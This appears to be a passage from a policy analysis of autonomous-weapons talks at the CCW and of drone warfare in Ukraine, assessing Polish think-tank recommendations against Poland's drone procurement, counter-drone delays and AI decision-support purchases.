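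The restraint weakened under the pressure of war. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, a month after Zaręba's paper, and approved anti-personnel mines for it in November 2024. In March 2026 ThePrint listed recent European withdrawals from the mine treaty, over threats from Russia, among the difficulties facing the talks on autonomous weapons. Poland, which had ratified the treaty in 2012 and destroyed its stockpile, gave notice of withdrawal in August 2025 and left in February 2026. It had never joined the cluster-munition treaty.

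Poland's withdrawal supports Zaręba's argument on the point that matters most to Warsaw. A treaty that binds Poland but not Russia is unlikely to last once Poland feels threatened. But Poland needed to leave only because the treaty had constrained it. The withdrawal also raises a problem for Zaręba's own proposal, because a government willing to leave a treaty can abandon a NATO interpretation of existing law even more easily.

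Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than mines, because a software update could allow a piloted drone to choose its own targets, and inspectors could not see the change from outside.

### The talks since 2023

The CCW states agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. The most important are that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that states should review new weapons. Others concern hacking, theft by terrorists and the protection of civilian research. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much human control is required.

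The talks made a little progress despite the "standstill" Zaręba described. In May 2023 the CCW's expert group agreed that states must not use such weapons unless they can do so within humanitarian law. That November the parties told the group to draft elements of an "instrument", without saying whether it would be binding. The group finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

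The definition Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) settles, at least for now, the dispute over whether an autonomous weapon must be able to learn. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It does not require the weapon to learn, so a drone with frozen software counts. France and China both accepted this.

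Sari warns that the wording may be too broad. It depends on what a combination is *capable* of, and requires only that the parts operate together. A distant sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could therefore count as part of a weapon system and need a legal review. This would matter for the data networks that the allies are building.

States agree less about control. They accepted that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment" and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Türkiye, a NATO member, then stated that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. To reach consensus, the delegations also deleted earlier wording on reliability, predictability and traceability, as well as a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Of these,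 traceability would matter most to an investigator in the lorry case. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

More than 70 governments were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work, up from 42 a year before, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the review conference in November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign gave its own, higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

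Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a majority of states began the week supporting a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions. At 3:30 on Saturday morning, the states were left with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status was not settled. Løvold is a disappointed supporter of a treaty, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

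Zaręba correctly predicted the deadlock but paid less attention to the American part in it. Løvold says that Washington and Moscow both weakened the text in September and again in November. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that both had objected to references to human control at an earlier session. The American position is a serious problem for a plan that begins in NATO. Among the allies, Norway, which borders Russia, wants negotiations whose aims include a binding instrument, while Türkiye opposes a treaty and the United States prefers more discussion of how existing rules apply. The allies may find it almost as hard to agree on a common interpretation as the whole CCW does. A smaller European group would have better prospects, but it would leave out the United States, Poland's main protector.

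Some of the work Zaręba wanted has begun elsewhere. In a field manual, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air and asks how humanitarian law applies to each. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops where delegates could work through such scenarios during the 2026 talks. If governments answered the questions jointly and published their answers, they would have something close to a common interpretation of the law.

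The other route is the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. Resolution 78/241 of December 2023 led to the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report on states' views. Resolution 79/62, a year later, led to consultations in New York. Russia voted against both, and in 2025 the United States joined it in opposing a further resolution. Poland appears to have abstained on Resolution 79/62, as did the Baltic states, Romania and Ukraine. If so, it was more reserved than most of Europe about moving the subject out of Geneva, which is consistent with preferring a forum where the military powers have a veto.

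Poland was not among the 26 states that spoke about autonomous weapons at the September 2026 preparatory session. Radziejowska had urged it to be active on the subject, which it can do without waiting for a consensus. In October 2025 Joanna Kulesza, writing for the Pulaski Foundation, another Polish think tank, recommended that Poland assess its existing and planned autonomous systems and set national standards for them. If the government published how it makes these assessments, its allies would have a concrete interpretation of the law to accept or dispute.

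## The case for drone forces and AI data systems after Ukraine

The armies in Ukraine fought mostly with drones steered by people, not with the autonomous weapons that diplomats were debating in Geneva. In her July 2025 Bulletin on these drones, Anna Maria Dyner argues that Russia and Belarus are building up drone production and drone troops, and that NATO's members need to do the same.

### The scale of Russian drone use

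By her account, the Russian army uses about 3,500 uncrewed systems a day for strikes, reconnaissance, jamming, supply and work with mines. It received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but Vladimir Putin complained in April 2025 that this was too few for superiority at the front. Russia was making about 100 strike drones a day and wanted to make 500.

A supply of 1.5 million drones a year is about 4,100 a day, slightly more than the army used. The two figures are compatible, but one can't be used to confirm the other, because a reconnaissance drone can fly many times and a small attack drone usually flies only once.

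Dyner's figure of 100 strike drones a day, or 36,500 a year, is easier to check. She evidently means larger, long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, since small attack drones are far more numerous. Defence24's *The economics of war* reports that more than 54,000 heavy drones struck Ukraine in 2025, or about 148 a day, so her figure looks realistic for the middle of that year and perhaps low for the year as a whole. In 2022 Ukrainian military intelligence expected Russia to be able to build 6,000 Shahed-type drones a year by 2025. That forecast was far too low, so it would be unwise to dismiss the target of 500 a day.

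Russia has also proposed a plant in Belarus that would make 100,000 drones a year, and both presidents have approved it. Its output would equal only about 7% of the drones the Russian army received in 2024. To Dyner, the plant matters more as a sign that the two countries will coordinate how they build and use drones.

Russia and Belarus are also reorganising their forces. Russia made its drone troops a separate service, which was due to be operational by the end of September 2025. Belarus placed its drone troops within its special forces and is adding drone units to artillery and mechanised brigades. She notes that Alexander Lukashenka does not share Putin's belief that drones will dominate the battlefield.

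Only one of her recommendations to NATO, the system for analysing what drones record, involves AI. She also wants the allies to produce more drones, with political backing, enough money, local arms firms and help from Ukraine, which knows how to make them cheaply and fast. She says they should protect tanks, artillery and air-defence systems from drones, and rethink how they shelter, supply and evacuate soldiers. She recommends jammers and anti-drone systems for ports, power stations, airports and borders. She also wants the allies to build drone forces, train them together and prepare civilians to help in a crisis.

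### Why jamming led to cables and guidance software

The pilot of an ordinary small drone receives the camera picture and sends steering commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75% of all the drones both sides used in 2024.

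One remedy for jamming is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. The cable carries the picture and commands, and a jammer cannot disturb them. Soviet anti-tank missiles trailed a wire in a similar way decades ago. A cable drone is more expensive than a radio drone, needs a bigger battery, carries less explosive and manoeuvres less well. Ukraine had the first models in 2023 but dropped them to concentrate on AI. Russia brought its own to the front in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped to drive Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region. Ukraine then hurried to catch up.

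The other remedy is terminal guidance, in which software takes over once the pilot has marked a target. If the software can lock on from a kilometre away, a jammer that protects only the last 300 metres takes effect too late. But if the enemy jams the whole front line, the pilot may lose control of the drone before seeing a target, leaving the software with nothing to follow. The head of a Ukrainian manufacturer described much the same problem in 2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a paper from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank.

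### Sorting what the drones record

Ukraine also uses AI to process battlefield data. Its Delta system gathers reports from drones, satellites, cameras and front-line units and shows them on one digital map, which commanders can open on a phone or tablet. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the inflow at tens of terabytes a day, more than people can watch. Software therefore ranks the live videos by how much is happening in them, so analysts see a column of vehicles before an empty field. It also helps detect and classify objects, though people still did most of the classifying when CSIS studied the system. Once analysts have logged a vehicle, its position appears on the map, and a commander can send a drone or artillery against it.

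A network of microphones called Zvook comes closer to Dyner's idea of using AI to find gaps in a country's own defences. Radar often misses low-flying drones, but microphones can pick them up. Zvook's software distinguishes the sound of a drone's engine from cars, birds and voices, and the detection typically reaches Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS puts the false-alarm rate at 1.6%, the price at about $500 per station and the network's coverage at roughly 20,000 square kilometres. Ukraine can leave many of its radars off until the microphones raise an alert, making the radars harder for Russia to find.

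### Is AI already decisive?

Dyner's case for drones is chiefly about quantity, and the evidence from Ukraine mostly supports her. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. It used open sources, including press interviews, official statements and combat footage. In one video a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested guidance software for almost two years still called it "raw".

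CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and found only partial autonomy. AI performed single tasks, such as recognising a vehicle or steering a drone's final approach to its target, while people decided whether to strike. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year.

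The case for AI rests largely on hit rates. Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, and CSIS both credit AI with a large increase in hit rates. OSW reports a similar rise but does not attribute it to AI.

| Source | Before | After | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% with autonomous navigation | A study based on interviews, including with firms that sell such software |
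| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% with AI | He names no source |
| OSW | 30% in 2022 | 70% two years later | A 2024 article in *Wired*, on Ukrainian drones in general |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, in which similar pilots attack similar targets with and without the software. CSIS's numbers also vary with the pilot. It says autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting success rate of 20% but not 10%. Elsewhere it reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without help. The software would roughly double their success rate, and the larger gains would go to beginners, which still matters a great deal to an army short of trained people.

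A hit may also achieve less than it seems to. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular weak point. OSW reports that 60–80% of strikes by small piloted attack drones still fail to destroy the target, because of armour as well as jamming.

The finding of partial autonomy has exceptions. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian expert who reported that some Russian drones flew in groups of up to six, chose their own targets and could attack without an operator's approval, which would make them autonomous weapons. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, equal to about 1% of Dyner's figure of 3,500.

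The success of the cable drones also suggests that AI was not yet decisive. Both armies badly needed a way around jamming and were working on guidance software, but in 2024 and early 2025 they turned to cable because it worked and factories could produce it in quantity.

Guidance software may have improved since, but not dramatically by June 2026, when Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported that pilots still flew most drones. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said AI was already changing the war, and he expected the largest effect from a single network that analyses the whole front and recommends decisions. He thought a "war of operating systems" with Russia could follow in three to five years. Ukraine keeps a human in the loop, but Tsvok warned that people might eventually slow such a system down. He runs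 the programme he was describing, so his forecast is probably somewhat optimistic, but like Dyner, he sees the main advantage in data.

Large numbers of cheap drones have already changed the fighting in Ukraine. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent attributed around 80% of battlefield casualties to small explosive drones. This doesn't mean a NATO army should copy Ukraine's. OSW points out that drones do well there partly because the front is more than 1,200 kilometres long and full of fortifications and minefields, which force Russian troops to move in small groups. Ukraine also used drones to make up for a shortage of shells. In *Drones do not win wars*, a commentary from a research institute in Lublin, Olchowski (2026) accepts that drones have limited Russia's advantage but argues that the classic components of military power still matter. Dyner doesn't say how much money the allies should move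 from aircraft or artillery to drones, which would be the hardest decision for a defence ministry that took her advice.

### The drones that entered Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, 21 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and allied forces shot some of them down, which no country on the Eastern Flank had done before, according to *Consequences and complications of Russian drones in NATO airspace* (Bornio, 2025). Poland called for urgent consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and the Alliance launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its eastern defences.

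Bornio took the response to the incursion as evidence that allied forces work well together, but it was also an expensive way to stop cheap drones. A senior NATO official admitted to RFE/RL (2025) that the best defence was not "a very expensive missile fired from a very, very expensive plane". Dyner had already called for anti-drone systems at key sites and along borders, and the incursion was stronger evidence for them than her figures were.

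PISM's later paper, *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), argues that Russia accompanied the drones with false stories meant to spread fear and turn Poles against Ukraine. By PISM's count, posts with the Polish hashtag for "not our war" drew more than 3 million views in the week around the incursion. Interceptors can't do much about disinformation. Dyner had treated drones as tools of hostile activity short of war, but mainly for sabotage and spying.

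The European Union proposed a "drone wall", a shared defence along its eastern border. *Eastern Flank Watch and European Drone Wall* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reported disputes over the plan's cost, feasibility and strategic focus. Poland went ahead with its own purchases.

### What Poland has bought

Poland's armed forces programme for 2025–2039 is classified, but drones and defences against them are among its main priorities, according to Poland Insight's *Defending Airspace from Drones Is Now a Top Priority for Poland* (2026). The defence minister signed the programme in December 2025. That month the army ordered 36 sets of ten Warmates, Polish drones that can circle before diving on a target. A broader agreement provides for more than 900 sets by the end of 2035.

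If all those sets have ten drones, Poland will receive over 9,000 in about ten years. The Russian army received that many drones every two or three days in 2024. Many of Russia's were smaller and cheaper, and a country at peace doesn't need to replace daily losses. But a stock of that size would not last Poland through a war like Ukraine's. It would need factories that can expand quickly, which is close to the first thing Dyner asked for.

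Other steps match her list more closely. Poland bought V-BAT reconnaissance drones for the Baltic (Adamowski, *Poland buys V-BAT drones to boost Baltic Sea naval operations*, 2026). Dyner had warned of growing risks to pipelines and cables there. A pilot scheme trains pupils and teachers in 16 secondary schools to fly drones and may expand to 500. The army also has an Inspectorate of Unmanned Weapon Systems, a more modest step than the separate service Russia created. The inspectorate took part in a meeting that the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *Spotkanie Dronowe* describes.

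Poland's defences against drones are running late. The main project, SAN, combines guns, guided rockets, interceptor drones and jammers, most of which already existed when Poland ordered the system in January 2026. The first deliveries were due by the end of 2026, but the defence ministry now expects them in 2027. InternetUA's *Польща відклала постачання систем ППО San для боротьби з російськими дронами* (2026), relaying a report by Wyborcza.biz, gives the probable cause as unfinished software, a program called Skyview that is supposed to connect all the parts. If the report is right, Poland is facing the problem that Dyner's advice on data systems addresses, because the weapons are of limited use until they can share information. Kongsberg, the Norwegian supplier, is building a plant near Gdańsk for the project, but series production there will start only in the first half of 2028, according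 to Großwald's *Kongsberg to Build a Counter-Drone Plant in Pomerania for Poland's SAN Programme* (2026).

Poland also ordered radar balloons for about $1 billion to detect low-flying drones and missiles, which were to be operational by the end of 2027. A dispute involving an American contractor has delayed them, according to Kamińska's *Poland's border surveillance balloons delayed by US contractor dispute* (2026). Wirtualna Polska's *Dostawa systemu do wykrywania dronów opóźniona. MON podaje nowy termin* (2026) puts the delay at nearly two years. Other equipment has arrived on time and fills part of the gap. American Merops interceptor drones reached Poland in November 2025. In August 2026 the army received more launchers for its short-range Pilica+ system, which can hit a drone 25 kilometres away, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska ma coraz więcej środków do zwalczania dronów* (2026).

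Poland has gone further than Dyner's single recommendation on AI. On 27 November 2026 the defence ministry signed a contract for the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the American company Palantir. The system will cost about $300 million over five years and serve every command and branch, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). The cyber force will continue to develop two Polish systems, Airon and Nefryt.

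The minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that Poland alone would hold the servers, encryption keys and data. That protects Polish secrets, but Poland would still need Palantir to maintain and update the software. Poland already relies on American troops, and this adds another form of dependence, although the minister argued that no other product offered the same capabilities. Dyner didn't discuss who should own the kind of system she proposed.

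### Building drones with Ukraine

Within a week of the incursion, Poland and Ukraine announced plans for a joint task force on drones, with shared training and production, according to European Interest's *Warsaw turns to Ukraine to upgrade its drone warfare expertise*. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, has since said that Ukraine has moved part of its drone and missile production to Poland, Online.UA's *Ukraine moves part of drone and missile production to Poland* reports.

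Dyner recommended cooperation with Ukraine and within NATO without saying which should come first. Synowiec (2026) recommends "Bilateral first, NATO later" in *Strategic pathways for Polish-Ukrainian drone cooperation*, a Pulaski Foundation report. Working directly with Ukraine would be faster and bring Polish firms more business, though Poland would carry more of the cost. NATO could later set common standards for the successful projects and buy their products in larger numbers. This order seems sensible because Ukrainian designs change so quickly that a drone model could easily become outdated before 32 allies reached an agreement.

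Trade figures make the partnership look more productive than it is. OSW reports that Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024, but it cites them to show how foreign drones reach Ukraine through third countries. China made 98% of the lightest drones that Ukraine imported in 2024, and about 90% of the fibre-optic cable on the market is Chinese. Dyner writes that China is practically giving Russia drone technology and parts, but she doesn't ask where the allies would get theirs. If they simply ordered more drones, many of the parts would probably come from China too.

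### Equipment that ages before it is used

Another drawback of buying in bulk is that the equipment can become outdated, as Poland has found. In May 2022 the army ordered 14 SKYctrl sets, which detect and stop drones, for more than 150 million zlotys, based on requirements it had written before Russia's full-scale invasion. By September 2026 the sets were outdated, according to Spider's Web's *Polski system antydronowy ma problem. Kupiony sprzęt nie nadąża za wojną* (2026). In 2025 Senator Mirosław Różański, a former general, asked the defence minister about reports of frequent false detections and of an upgrade that might cost 200 million zlotys, more than the reported value of the original contract.

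The threat is still changing. Russia now has jet-powered drones that fly two and a half to three times as fast as a Shahed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sześć sekund na zestrzelenie. Rosyjskie drony odrzutowe poważnie zagrażają Polsce* (2026). Interceptors that Poland buys to stop Shaheds may be too slow to catch these drones. The Warmate agreement runs until 2035, and a 2025 design is unlikely to last that long without major changes.

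This is a good argument against large stocks, but a weaker one against Dyner's call for more production. A factory can change its design between batches if the contract allows it. Frequent changes also cause problems. Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 models of uneven quality, and when the government introduced stricter certification in December 2024, deliveries to the front slowed. Poland will have to accept some of that disorder if it wants to keep up.

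Software can adapt faster if the buyer has arranged for updates. When a new type of drone appears over Ukraine, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the system, and then they update every microphone station remotely. In Poland, a senator was still asking about the upgrade two years after the last SKYctrl delivery.
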